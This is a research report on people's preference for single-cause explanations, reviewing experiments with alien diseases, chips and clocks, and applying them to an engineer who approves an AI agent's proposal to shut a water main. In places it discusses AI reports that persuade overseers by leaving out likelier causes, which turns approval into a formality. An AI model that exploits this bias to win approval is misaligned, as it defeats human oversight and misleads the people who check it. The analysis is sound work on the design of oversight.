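# Human preference for simple explanations and its cost in overseeing AI decisions

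## Why does the number of reasons in an AI's report matter to the person checking it?

When several explanations fit the same facts, people tend to favour the one with the fewest causes, often even after the evidence has turned against it. Psychologists have measured this tendency in experiments on medical diagnosis and similar puzzles. A cause here is an event or condition that an explanation cites as having produced the thing it explains. In this report, "simplicity preference" means favouring the explanation with fewer causes more than the probabilities warrant. People can also weigh only a few interacting factors at once.

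Both findings are relevant to supervising artificial intelligence. An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, and it must get a person's consent before taking some of those actions. That person, the overseer, has to approve, reject or correct a decision that the agent usually has more data about and has analysed further than she has. She sees a decision report, which is the agent's account of the decision. It may contain causes ("the valve stuck") and considerations, which are reasons for or against the decision ("closing the valve cuts off a school"). A report with one reason and a report with six can leave her with quite different beliefs about the same decision, even if every reason is true.

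### Agents that defer to a person

Some theoretical work on AI safety designs agents around this kind of handover. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that holds many possible models of the world and updates its belief in each as observations come in. At every step it keeps the most probable models, enough to cover a fixed share of its belief (95%, say), and looks for the plan with the best worst-case expected result among them. Because such a pessimistic agent avoids anything new, it also has a mentor, who may be a human. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do appreciably better than its own cautious plan, or when even its best plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring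 falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause a type of event that has not happened before. In the general case, however, the computation required makes the agent impossible to run.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a related result for an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent comes close to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. They have in mind something like a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and takes over when a case becomes difficult.

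Both the performance and safety guarantees depend heavily on the mentor. The agent is guaranteed to perform only as well as the mentor, and the unprecedented event will probably not happen unless the mentor chooses the action that causes it. The mentor's job in these models is also fairly easy, since he only picks an action himself. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, the agent yields to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops below a threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out that this mentor needs to know one safe action and need not recognise every catastrophic one. Schemes in which a human watches and blocks bad actions require more of the human, and Cohen and Hutter warn that such a human may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to critical failure.

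An overseer who approves or rejects an action based on a report has the harder job, and she does it using information the agent chose. The proofs don't cover her. If she misreads the report and approves a bad action, the agent has deferred as its designers intended, but the bad action still goes ahead.

### A burst pipe, or two smaller faults

In an invented example, a water utility uses an AI agent to monitor the sensors in its network. One morning the agent detects low pressure in one district, and residents there report discoloured water. The agent proposes to shut the main that feeds the district and asks the engineer on duty to approve.

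A cracked main would explain both signs, since water escapes through the crack and soil gets in. Two separate faults would also explain them, with a failing pump lowering the pressure and stirred-up sediment colouring the water in the pipes. If the main has cracked, the engineer should shut it. If the pump and sediment are the cause, shutting the main would needlessly cut off several thousand households, and she would do better to start the standby pump and flush the pipes.

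Suppose (the figures, like the town, are invented) that a main like this one cracks in 1 week out of 1,000, the pump starts to fail in 1 week out of 20, and something disturbs the sediment in 1 week out of 25. These are base rates, which measure how common each cause is before anyone knows anything about the case. A prior probability is the probability of a whole explanation before the evidence comes in. For the crack, it is the base rate, 0.001. For the failing pump and disturbed sediment together, it is 1/20 × 1/25 = 1/500, or 0.002, if the two occur independently.

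The posterior probability is the probability of an explanation once the evidence has been taken into account. Bayes' rule gives it:

posterior = (prior × probability of the signs if the explanation is true) ÷ (the sum of that same product over all the explanations)

If either explanation would certainly produce both signs, and nothing else could, the probability of the crack is 0.001 ÷ 0.003, or about one third, and the probability of the pair is about two thirds. (This ignores the tiny chance that all three faults occurred at once.) If a cracked main discolours the water only half the time, the probability of the crack falls to 0.0005 ÷ 0.0025, or one fifth.

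The explanation with two causes is more likely here, but only because of the particular numbers. If the pump and the sediment each caused trouble in 1 week out of 50, each would still be twenty times as common as a crack, but they would coincide in only 1 week out of 2,500, so the crack would be 2.5 times as likely as the two together. The engineer needs the rates to choose between the explanations, and can't do it just by counting causes or by knowing that pumps fail more often than mains crack. An agent might well write "A cracked main would explain both signs" in a short report, but that is true whatever the rates are, so it doesn't help the engineer choose.

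### Causal, contrastive and selective explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) gives a well-known answer to the question of what an AI agent should tell the person checking it. The review draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller argues that AI researchers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) had made the same criticism in *Explainable AI*. They checked a reading list that researchers in the field had compiled for a workshop and found that, of 17 articles on the topic, 11 cited no behavioural research on how people explain things and only one built its method on such research.

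Miller quotes the philosopher David Lewis: "To explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history." On the usual account, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Miller distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons to think a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. A decision report generally has to do some of both. The engineer wants to know why the water is brown and why that is a reason to shut a main.

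A contrastive explanation tells the listener why one thing happened, or why someone chose it, *rather than another*, which is called the foil. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason for that too. Similarly, in the engineer's case, "Pressure is low and the water is brown" may explain why the agent wants to act rather than do nothing. It doesn't explain why the agent wants to shut the main rather than flush the pipes and start the standby pump, because both signs would be there either way.

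Most of the scholars Miller reviews hold that every why-question has a foil, even when nobody mentions it. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber argue that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind. The dispute hardly matters for an overseer, because she can always reject the proposal, and that gives her question at least one foil. But she may have a different foil in mind from the one the agent addresses.

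Selective explanation means giving a few of the causes and leaving out the rest. People do this all the time and can hardly avoid it. Miller cites a story of a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, whose causal chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes. People who explain the accident mention very few of them. They tend to choose recent causes over remote ones, deliberate acts over accidents, and abnormal conditions over normal ones. For example, people find "faulty seals" a better explanation for the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere". The explosion needed the oxygen too, but people leave it out because it is present at every launch.

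### Miller's case for short contrastive reports

These findings make a reasonable case for brevity. Miller argues that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that a complete explanation would burden them too much. A contrastive explanation is also easier to produce. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs, without going into eyes, wings or stingers. An overseer who states the alternative she has in mind (the foil) also shows which part of the system's reasoning she doesn't follow.

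The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, and listeners seem to expect this. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, participants predicted the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who also received irrelevant details about him predicted less extreme grades, higher for the 3-hour student and lower for the 31-hour student. In a later study, the effect disappeared when the experimenters told participants that the details had been picked at random. Miller takes this to mean that people assume whatever a speaker includes is relevant. An agent that adds minor considerations to its report may therefore weaken the influence of the one that should decide the case.

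The psychologist Denis Hilton, whose work Miller builds on, divides explaining into two stages, working out what caused an event and then presenting that to a listener. Nearly all the advice about contrast and selection concerns the second stage and assumes that the diagnosis is right. The seals and the oxygen were both there, so the only question was which to mention. The engineer overseeing the agent still has to find out which explanation is true. If the agent selects the cracked main and leaves out the pump and the sediment, it has followed the advice but hidden the other possible causes, which she most needed to check.

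One study in Miller's review conflicts with his argument for selection. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the underlying causes). People understood the system best when the explanations were both sound and complete, although this took them more effort. Explanations that were sound but incomplete were the least popular and drew the most requests for clarification. A short, true, contrastive report is also sound but incomplete. Recommending songs is very different from making decisions about water mains, so the study is only weak evidence that leaving things out of a report has drawbacks even when everything left in is correct.

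### Persuading the overseer or informing her

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people preferred one-clause explanations to likelier ones with several clauses. In their survey *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) cite this finding and ask whether an AI system's explanations should mainly convince people to accept its conclusions, perhaps with a simple, plausible but unlikely story, or teach them what is most probably true. They also cite the psychologist Derek Koehler's finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim more likely, and ask whether a system should exploit such weaknesses or protect people from them.

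Miller writes that if the goal is trust, it may be better to give a less likely explanation that people find more convincing, provided "we want them to act in some positive way". He acknowledges that the explainer and the listener then have different goals. This is defensible in some settings. For example, a patient who refuses a kidney operation she needs may be better off hearing a simple reason, even if the full story is more complicated.

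Leaving out reasons to keep a report simple is much harder to defend when the reader is an overseer, because her approval is useful only if she would have rejected a bad proposal. If a report would persuade her whether or not the agent is right, her check is only a formality. Weld and Bansal suggest making explanations interactive, so that people can explore the details until they are satisfied. This helps sceptical readers, but it does less for someone already satisfied by the first simple explanation.

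Telling persuasion from information takes some care over what to measure. Accuracy is how often the overseer's judgements are right. Calibration is the match between how confident she is and how often she is right: if she says "80% sure" a hundred times, she should be right about eighty times. Overreliance means accepting the AI system's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. These come apart easily. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, 80 of them good, and three engineers judge them all:

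| Engineer | What she does | Right judgements | Stated confidence | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | approves everything | 80 | 80% | 20 of 20 |
| Beth | approves everything | 80 | 99% | 20 of 20 |
| Carla | rejects all 20 bad proposals and 20 good ones | 80 | 80% | 0 of 20 |

All three engineers are equally accurate, so an experimenter who recorded only accuracy could not tell them apart. Ana is perfectly calibrated but catches no bad proposals. Beth also catches none, and she is far too confident. Carla is the only one who stops any bad proposals, but she also rejects 20 good ones. Whether her approach is better depends on how much harm a wrongly closed main does compared with a wrongly delayed repair.

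Asking the engineers how much they trust the agent wouldn't settle it either, because someone can distrust a system and still have to follow its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is what people do with the advice. Out of 729 search results, the review found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance with objective metrics. Twenty of them tested novices, so most of this evidence comes from people who know much less about their task than a duty engineer knows about hers.

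## Do people prefer fewer causes even when the evidence points to more?

A preference for fewer causes is often hard to tell apart from good sense. Suppose Cheryl feels tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach. She may be pregnant, or she may have mononucleosis, have stopped exercising and have caught a virus. When the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall gave people cases like this in 1993, participants rated the single cause as both a better explanation and more probable. But three separate causes seldom coincide, so pregnancy could be much rarer than any one of them and still be more likely than all three together. The participants seem to have thought so too. They had also rated how probable each cause was by itself, and Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, points out that in every case the product of the three ratings was lower than the rating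 for the single cause.

To show that people prefer simple explanations, a researcher needs a case in which several causes are more likely than one, and has to tell people the probabilities. David Lagnado tried this in his 1994 master's thesis. He described a patient with two symptoms, caused either by one disease or by two diseases, one for each symptom, and told participants how probable each explanation was. Most of them followed the probabilities. They preferred the pair of diseases when it was more likely, and found the two explanations equally good when the probabilities were equal. This is only weak evidence against a simplicity preference, because the participants were 20 graduate students in computer science, and each saw the same patient with all three sets of probabilities, which probably made the purpose of the experiment obvious.

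### One disease or two

Lombrozo set Lagnado's puzzle on an invented planet, where medical knowledge wouldn't help. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, a Humel infection causes only the spots, and nothing else causes either. Students at an elite university picked the "most satisfying" explanation from a list of every disease and every pair of diseases.

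When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. Another group chose between two diseases that each explained all the symptoms, one present in about 50 of the planet's 750 aliens and the other in about 73, and 92% chose the more common one. So people care about both simplicity and probability. Of those in the first group who chose the single disease, 39% said that it was more probable, 39% that one disease was enough to account for both symptoms, and only 17% that it was simpler. Those who mentioned probability may well have been right, because if all three diseases are about equally common and each affects fewer than half the aliens, having one is more likely than having two.

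Lombrozo therefore gave 144 more students the base rates. The single disease always affected 50 aliens in 750. The other two diseases affected 50 aliens each in one version of the questionnaire and 610 and 620 in another, with six versions in between. In the version with 610 and 620, about 504 aliens should have both diseases by chance, ten times as many as have the single one. Each student saw only one version, and 18 students saw each.

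Overall, 71% of the students chose the single disease over the pair. That share fell as the pair became more likely, so the students took the probabilities into account. But even when the pair was ten times more likely, 39% (7 of 18) still found the single disease more satisfying.

Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the preference for fewer causes. The students also had to calculate the chance of two things both happening. About 69% got it right, and getting it right had almost no bearing on which explanation they had chosen.

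A better objection is that the pair is ten times more likely only if the two diseases are independent. A student who believed having Morad's disease makes a Humel infection less likely could reasonably have favoured the single disease. When Lombrozo asked 20 undergraduates whether having one disease makes a second more or less likely, they split evenly. But when Lombrozo and Rutstein (2004) asked about two diseases "with similar symptoms" in *Simplicity in Explanation*, an earlier account of some of the same research, 80% of their students answered that having one makes the other less likely.

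Lombrozo and Rutstein dealt with this by using a topic where people assume the opposite. Most students (again 80%) thought that someone who has read a book is more likely to have read another on a similar topic. So the researchers rewrote the puzzle with books in place of diseases and facts in place of symptoms. An alien knows two facts, and has read either one book that contains both or two books that contain one each. If beliefs about dependence explained the choice, far fewer students should have chosen the single book than the single disease. The share was 46% for both. With 24 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but probably not a large one.

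### A factor of about four

Lombrozo also estimated the size of the preference. Let r be the probability of the single disease divided by the probability of the pair, so that r is 1/10 when the pair is ten times likelier. She fitted a logistic regression to the students' choices, which here means finding the a and b that best fit this equation:

ln(share choosing one disease ÷ share choosing two) = a + b × ln(r)

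If students chose each explanation in proportion to its probability, 1 student in 11 would pick the single disease when r is 1/10, and this would give a = 0 and b = 1. If b is below 1, the students are giving the base rates too little weight. If a is above 0, they favour the single disease before taking the base rates into account, as they would if they gave it a higher prior probability.

Lombrozo estimated b at about 0.8, not significantly different from 1, and a, the lean towards the single disease, at 1.31. The students as a group therefore behaved as if the odds of the single disease over the pair were e^1.31, or about 3.7, times what the base rates implied (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). If the base rates had made the two explanations equally likely, a group with this lean would choose the single disease 79% of the time (3.7 out of 4.7), which is the prior probability Lombrozo attributes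 to them.

People rarely learn how common something is by reading a figure, so Lombrozo repeated the task with 108 students who saw the aliens on a computer. For each disease, ten screens showed 75 aliens between them, some testing positive, for two seconds a screen. This time the implied prior was 68%. Here are the shares who chose the single disease in the two experiments, next to the shares one would expect if choices mirrored the odds, with and without the factor of four:

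| Odds, one disease to two | Expected from the odds alone | Expected with the odds multiplied by 4 | Students who read the base rates | Students who saw the aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 47% | 78% | 89% | 59% |
| 2:3 | 40% | 73% | 61% | not tested |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 29% | 39% | 41% |

In every row where the pair is more likely, the students chose the single disease more often than the odds alone predict. The factor of four is only a rough measure of the gap. At 1:10 it predicts 29%, but the students' choices correspond to a factor of six or seven. Two or three students account for most of that discrepancy, so it may be noise, but it may also mean that people underweight base rates when they are very lopsided. The students who saw the aliens had a b of only 0.62. A factor of about four is a fair summary of one experiment,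 but I wouldn't expect the next one to reproduce it exactly.

### Doing the multiplication for people

Lombrozo gave another 48 students the version in which the odds were 2:3. Half of them also read how many aliens had each pair of diseases, so they could see that about 73 aliens had the pair that would explain Treda's symptoms, while 50 had the single disease. Only 17% of this half chose the single disease, compared with 61% of the students who read the same base rates without the added numbers.

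To check whether the students had simply inferred from the added numbers what the experimenter wanted, Lombrozo left the numbers out for the other half and asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one. That wording is at least as strong a hint, yet 46% still chose the single disease, which is not significantly below 61%. The students in this group who had failed the arithmetic problem were much more likely to choose the single disease. Asking about likelihood seems to get some people to multiply, if they know how, while stating the product works for nearly everyone.

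This largely reconciles Lombrozo's results with Lagnado's, since Lagnado told his participants the probability of the pair. It may also explain why adults showed no simplicity preference in Bonawitz and Lombrozo's *Occam's Rattle* (2012). The experiment used a toy with a light and a fan. A blue chip dropped into the toy set off both, a red chip set off the light, and a green chip set off the fan. The experimenter counted the chips into a container with each participant, poured them into a bag, and then tipped the bag towards the toy, pretending it was an accident. The light and the fan both came on. The experimenter said that one or two chips might have fallen in, and asked which ones had.

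Bonawitz and Lombrozo varied the number of chips of each colour so that drawing a red and a green chip was between one and six times as likely as a draw that included a blue chip. At equal odds, 8 of the 16 preschool children said a blue chip had fallen in, and only one said a red and a green. When the pair was six times as likely, 10 of 16 named the pair, but 5 still named the blue chip. So the children leaned towards one cause but also responded to the odds, much as Lombrozo's students had. A second experiment, in which a mechanical claw picked up the chips, gave similar results.

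Of the 64 adults, 52 named the pair, including 10 of the 16 who had equal odds. Bonawitz and Lombrozo counted a blue chip together with a red or green one as part of the simple explanation. A blue chip by itself was only a third as likely as the pair even in the equal-odds condition, so the adults' answers were sensible. Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that the adults could work out the odds for themselves, and that people fall back on simplicity when they have nothing more reliable to go on. I find this plausible, because the adults had just helped to count the chips, and it's easier to see that a bag contains 36 red and green chips and one blue than to multiply two disease rates. The experimenter also asked what had happened, not which explanation was satisfying, but Lombrozo's "most likely" group suggests that the wording alone makes only a modest difference.

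These results also cast some doubt on the figure of 79%. Lombrozo derived the prior probability from the students' choices by assuming probability matching, meaning that the share of people who choose an explanation equals the probability the group assigns to it. But when she stated the numbers for the pairs, 17% of the students chose the single disease, while matching would have given 40%. Bonawitz and Lombrozo's adults named the blue chip 12 times, while matching would have given about 19. People who can see the odds seem to choose the likelier explanation more often than they would under matching.

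If the students who read only the base rates were doing the same, then the 39% at odds of 1:10 would be a minority who never compared the odds, or got the comparison badly wrong, while the majority got it right. The students would not all have shared a moderate lean. Each student answered only once, so we can't tell from their choices which account is correct. A newer paper, *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, offers some evidence for the shared lean. Its 766 participants reported what information they had relied on, and they generally combined simplicity with probability rather than using only one. Such self-reports are not very reliable, though. On either account, the 79% describes a group's choices, not how confident any student was.

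### Fewer causes or fewer unexplained causes

So far "simpler" has meant citing fewer causes, which is called node simplicity. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) compares it with root simplicity, which counts only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained. In the alien puzzle, the single disease is simpler by both measures. The two counts differ when one cause in an explanation produces others.

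Suppose, in the water utility's case, that roadworks cut the power to the pump and also shook the sediment loose. An agent that reports this cites three causes (the roadworks, the pump failure and the loose sediment) and leaves only the roadworks unexplained. If the agent instead reports the pump failure and the loose sediment as unrelated, it cites two causes and leaves both unexplained. The roadworks explanation has better root simplicity, even though its node simplicity is worse.

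Pacer and Lombrozo gave people the same kind of choice with alien diseases. Morad's and Tritchet's diseases together caused Treda's symptoms. She could have developed the two diseases independently or got both from a third, Hummel's disease. In this version, 83% of participants chose the explanation that included Hummel's disease, although it cited three causes and the alternative cited two. In another version, Tritchet's disease alone caused the symptoms, and it could arise on its own or from Hummel's. Both explanations then had one unexplained cause, and 44% of participants chose the longer one. Node simplicity would favour the shorter explanation in both versions.

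But a common cause is often likelier than a coincidence, so the 83% might again have been responding to probability. In a second experiment, 291 participants first saw 120 aliens, ten at a time, with markings that showed which diseases each one had. The number of aliens with Morad's and Tritchet's diseases but not Hummel's ranged from three times the number with all three down to a third of it. For the chain of two diseases, people's choices followed these frequencies. For the three diseases, they favored the common cause, Hummel's, as if it had a prior probability of 0.69 (confidence interval 0.60 to 0.76), or odds of about 2.2 to 1. When the coincidence was twice as common, choosing in proportion to the frequencies would have led a third of them to pick Hummel's, but 69% did.

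This preference for Hummel's disease appeared only when the frequencies didn't already favour it. The preference was stronger when Hummel's disease more reliably caused the other two, but even when the link was weak, 53% chose Hummel's disease at the same odds of two to one against it.

This complicates any rule about keeping decision reports short. When an agent adds a root cause to its report, the report gets longer and may also become more persuasive than the evidence warrants. The roadworks story could appeal to the engineer because it traces both the pump and the sediment to one cause, whether or not anyone was digging near them.

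This would be difficult to catch by asking her why she agreed. In each of Pacer and Lombrozo's four experiments, about 2% to 11% of participants mentioned simplicity when justifying their choice, and some of them were defending the explanation with more unexplained causes. Many more participants cited probability.

### What people remember after choosing

Lombrozo also asked the students who saw the aliens on a computer to estimate, after choosing an explanation, how common each disease was. The single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. When the odds were 1:2, students who had chosen the pair of diseases estimated 8% on average, and students who had chosen the single disease estimated 19%. At 1:10, the averages were 10% and 29%. The gap at 1:10 was not statistically significant by itself, because there were few students and their estimates varied widely, but it was clear when Lombrozo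 analysed the two conditions together. The two groups' estimates for the other diseases did not differ significantly.

An error of this size can make a bad choice look like a good one. At odds of 1:2, the other two diseases affected about 36% and 37% of the aliens, so about 13% should have had both. Someone who remembers the single disease at 19% will conclude that it was the likelier explanation all along, when in fact it was half as likely. (At 1:10 even the inflated estimate doesn't rescue the choice, because about 67% of the aliens should have had the pair.)

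It isn't clear from this whether the wrong estimate or the choice of explanation came first. Some students may have misjudged the frequency and so chosen the single disease. Lombrozo thought it more likely that the choice had distorted the estimate, because the overestimates appeared only where the single disease was an unlikely explanation. Pacer and Lombrozo tested this directly with 168 participants and the three-disease puzzle. Some chose an explanation and then estimated how many of the 120 aliens had had each combination of diseases. The others made their estimates first, after a filler question that kept the delay the same.

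Distortion was the gap a participant remembered minus the true gap. If 18 aliens had all three diseases and 54 had the coincidental pair, the true gap was −36. A participant who remembered 30 and 45 had a gap of −15, and so a distortion of 21 aliens in favour of Hummel's disease. People who chose Hummel's disease generally showed more distortion than people who chose the coincidence. When the two were equally common, this difference was about 27 aliens larger among participants who chose before estimating. When the coincidence was three times as common, it was about 13 larger. When the evidence favoured Hummel's disease, the order made no detectable difference.

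This is decent evidence that committing to an explanation changes what people remember, since people were randomly assigned to choose first or not. But they picked their own explanations, and part of the larger difference may come from people who chose the coincidence, whose memories seem to have been slightly less distorted if they chose first. So choosing may pull memory towards whichever explanation a person has picked. Either effect would be a problem for an overseer. If the engineer settles on a cracked main after reading the first line of the report and then tries to recall how often mains crack, her memory is no longer an independent check on her decision.

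### Students and online participants

Everyone in Lombrozo's 2007 experiments was a student at an elite university, with an average age between 20 and 22. In the experiment with eight sets of base rates, 12% may have taken "Morad's disease never causes purple spots" to mean that an alien with Morad's disease can't have purple spots, which rules out the pair. These students all chose the single disease, but leaving them out lowers the implied prior from 79% to 76%, so the misreading doesn't explain the main result.

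Pacer and Lombrozo recruited participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Between 43% and 57% of the participants in each experiment passed checks on whether they had read and understood the material, and the analyses leave out the rest. The researchers had set the checks in advance, and the main results held when they relaxed them, which increased the samples by 15% to 36%. Because the reported figures come from people who read carefully, the preference for fewer causes is harder to dismiss as carelessness, but an overseer at the end of a long shift may be more like the people who failed the checks.

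I'm more concerned that so few research groups have produced the evidence. *Inside Ockham's Razor*, a later paper by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, cites four papers in which people favoured the simpler explanation even though the complex one was more probable. Lombrozo is an author of three. The same paper also lists studies, mostly with different tasks and materials, in which people preferred the complex explanation. None of the experiments here involved people with years of experience in the subject or choices that had consequences for anybody.

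### The factor of four applied to the burst pipe

With those cautions, we can work out how the factor of four would affect the engineer's decision. Suppose that the network is old and in poor condition. In any given week, there is a 4% chance that a main like this one is cracked, a 30% chance that the pump is failing and a 40% chance that something has stirred up the sediment. These figures are invented too. Everything else is the same as in the first version of the example.

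If the pump and the sediment are independent, both go wrong in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of weeks. The odds of a cracked main rather than both of these faults are therefore 4 to 12, a probability of 25%. (This leaves out the half a per cent of weeks in which all three happen.) The engineer should be reluctant to shut the main.

If an engineer gave the single cause the extra weight that students in Lombrozo's study gave it, she would multiply its odds by 4, from 1:3 to 4:3. Her estimate of the chance of a cracked main would rise from 25% to about 57%. She would then be inclined to approve the closure she had rightly been inclined to reject, even if everything the agent told her was true.

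Any factor above 3 would lead the engineer to favor the cracked main, which is the wrong explanation. The ends of Lombrozo's confidence interval, 2.3 and 6, give the cracked main probabilities of 43% and 67%. Pacer and Lombrozo's factor of 2.2 gives about 43%, which is too high, but the engineer would still favor the right explanation.

Applying the alien study to water mains is only an illustration. A duty engineer knows how often pumps fail and will have to answer for the closure, and she may be very different from the average of 144 students. Nobody has measured a factor for people in her position.

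When Lombrozo did the multiplication for the students, the share choosing the less likely explanation fell from 61% to 17%. This may be the most useful result for designing the engineer's report. Instead of giving her the three base rates to combine, an agent could present the same information by writing that the two smaller faults coincide in about 12 weeks out of 100, and that a main like this one has a crack in about 4.

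## Why do simple explanations seem more probable than they are?

Betting on one cause over two is usually sensible, and Bayes' rule shows why. It has a form that compares two explanations directly, called the odds form:

(posterior of 1 ÷ posterior of 2) = (probability of the evidence if 1 is true ÷ probability of the evidence if 2 is true) × (prior of 1 ÷ prior of 2)

The middle term is the likelihood ratio. "Likelihood" here means the probability of the evidence given the explanation, not the probability that the explanation is true. An explanation can therefore end up more probable than its rival either because it was more probable beforehand or because it makes the evidence more probable.

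Suppose cause A always produces two effects, cause B always produces the first of them, and cause C always produces the second. If both effects occur, A alone explains them as well as B and C together do (the likelihood ratio is 1), so only the priors matter. If each cause is present 20% of the time, independently of the others, A has a prior of 20% and the pair has a prior of 20% × 20% = 4%, so the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the single cause. If each cause is present only 1% of the time, the odds are 100 to 1. Someone who knows only that the possible causes are rare and unconnected should therefore bet on a single cause.

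But causes are rare and unconnected in some cases and not in others. *Ockham's Razor* (Sober, 2026) argues that the advice to prefer simple explanations, when it is good, usually rests on empirical assumptions of this kind. It also separates two versions of the advice for cases where A is enough to explain something. The "razor of silence" is to leave B out and make no claim about whether it is present, while the "razor of denial" is to conclude that B is absent.

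Leaving a cause B out of an explanation adds no risk of error, since "A" can't be less probable than "A and B". But an explanation that denies B is more probable than one that includes it only if B is unlikely when A is present. If B is present 80% of the time whether or not A is, "A and not B" is a quarter as probable as "A and B".

### Causes that an explanation rules out

When people compare explanations, they seem to confuse not mentioning a cause with ruling it out. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo describe an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours, both of which misplaced spring-plugs would cause. Worn gears would make it run slow, and a winding malfunction would make it skip hours.

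Someone who blames only misplaced spring-plugs is also claiming that the gears and the winding are fine, just as someone who blames only the gears and the winding is claiming that the spring-plugs are in place. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo use Sober's terms and call an explanation "atheist" if it rules out the other causes and "agnostic" if it leaves them open. They suspected that people reason as if explanations were agnostic, even when the wording explicitly rules out the other causes.

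When each cause is present 20% of the time, this makes little difference:

- A without B or C: 20% × 80% × 80% = 12.8%
- B and C without A: 20% × 20% × 80% = 3.2%

The single cause wins by 4 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 if we ignore the absences. But suppose each cause is present 80% of the time:

- A without B or C: 80% × 20% × 20% = 3.2%
- B and C without A: 80% × 80% × 20% = 12.8%

The pair is now four times as probable as the single cause, because sound parts are rare in these clocks and the single-cause explanation needs two of them, while the pair needs only one. A person who ignores the faults that must be absent compares the 80% chance of one fault with the 64% chance of two, and still picks the single cause.

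If every cause is present with probability p, the odds of one cause over two are 1/p when we ignore absent causes and (1 − p)/p when we count them. Because 1/p is always above 1, a person who ignores absent causes will favour the single cause however common the causes are. When absent causes are counted, the odds fall below 1 once p passes one half, so two causes become more probable than one.

| How often each cause is present | Odds of one cause to two, ignoring absences | Odds of one cause to two, counting absences |
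|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100:1 | 99:1 |
| 20% | 5:1 | 4:1 |
| 50% | 2:1 | 1:1 |
| 80% | 5:4 | 1:4 |

### Clocks, oil and power

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo tested this in three main studies with 982 American participants. In the first, 291 people read about the clocks and similar cases. Text and a picture showed that each cause was present in either 20% or 80% of cases. Participants then answered on a scale from −5 to 5. The labels at the ends of the scale stated which causes were absent, for example "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)". Below, positive numbers mean a lean towards the single cause.

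At 20%, the average rating was 1.84 towards the single cause, which was the correct answer. The 80% case swaps the chances of presence and absence, so people who counted absences should have averaged about −1.84. The actual average was 1.13, still towards the single cause, which was now the wrong answer.

Only 96 of the people who made this judgement happened to see both frequencies. About 43% of them favoured the single cause at both, as someone who ignores absences would, 14% switched to the pair when the causes were common, and nearly half fitted neither pattern. The sample is small and Vrantsidis and Lombrozo had not planned this analysis, so the averages are better evidence. A follow-up study, in which people rated all eight combinations of present and absent causes, reproduced those averages.

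The second study, with 389 people, made the absences matter to the outcome in one version. Machine A needed 4 ounces of oil when its light came on, machines B and C needed 2 ounces each, and exactly 4 ounces were missing from the store-room. Refilling all three machines would have used 8 ounces, so anyone who attributed the missing oil to machine A had to assume that nobody had refilled B or C. In the comparison version, A needed both mineral and synthetic oil, B needed only mineral, C needed only synthetic, and both kinds were missing. Refilling B and C as well as A would not have changed which kinds were missing.

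When refills were common, the average preference for the single cause fell from 1.67 in the comparison version to 0.72 in the version where absences mattered. (One passage of the preprint swaps these figures, but its regression coefficients fit only the order given here.) The share of people who switched to the pair when the causes were common rose from 16% to 34%, but 52% still favoured the single cause at both frequencies.

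In the third study, with 302 people, some participants read about machines that were either on or off. Others read about machines in high-power or low-power mode, each using a stated number of watts, so the absence of high power had an effect of its own. The on/off group leaned towards the single cause by 2.52 when causes were rare, but towards the pair by only 0.90 when causes were common. The high/low group leaned towards the single cause by 2.19 when causes were rare and towards the pair by 1.89 when they were common, so on average the bias was gone in that group.

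The third study is less conclusive than it looks. When a machine in low-power mode counts as a cause, both explanations name three causes, so neither is simpler. The bias might have disappeared because people now noticed the absences, or because neither explanation was shorter. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo accept that other reasons for liking short explanations could still be at work. They can fairly rule out that people assume all causes are rare, or that causes seldom occur together, since changing "off" to "low-power" shouldn't affect either assumption.

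Something besides the wording also mattered. The on/off group in the third study had much the same task as the people in the second study for whom absences mattered, yet one group leaned towards the pair and the other towards the single cause. The third study used only two of the second study's four topics, so the size of the bias probably depends a good deal on the topic.

### The alien and the burst pipe again

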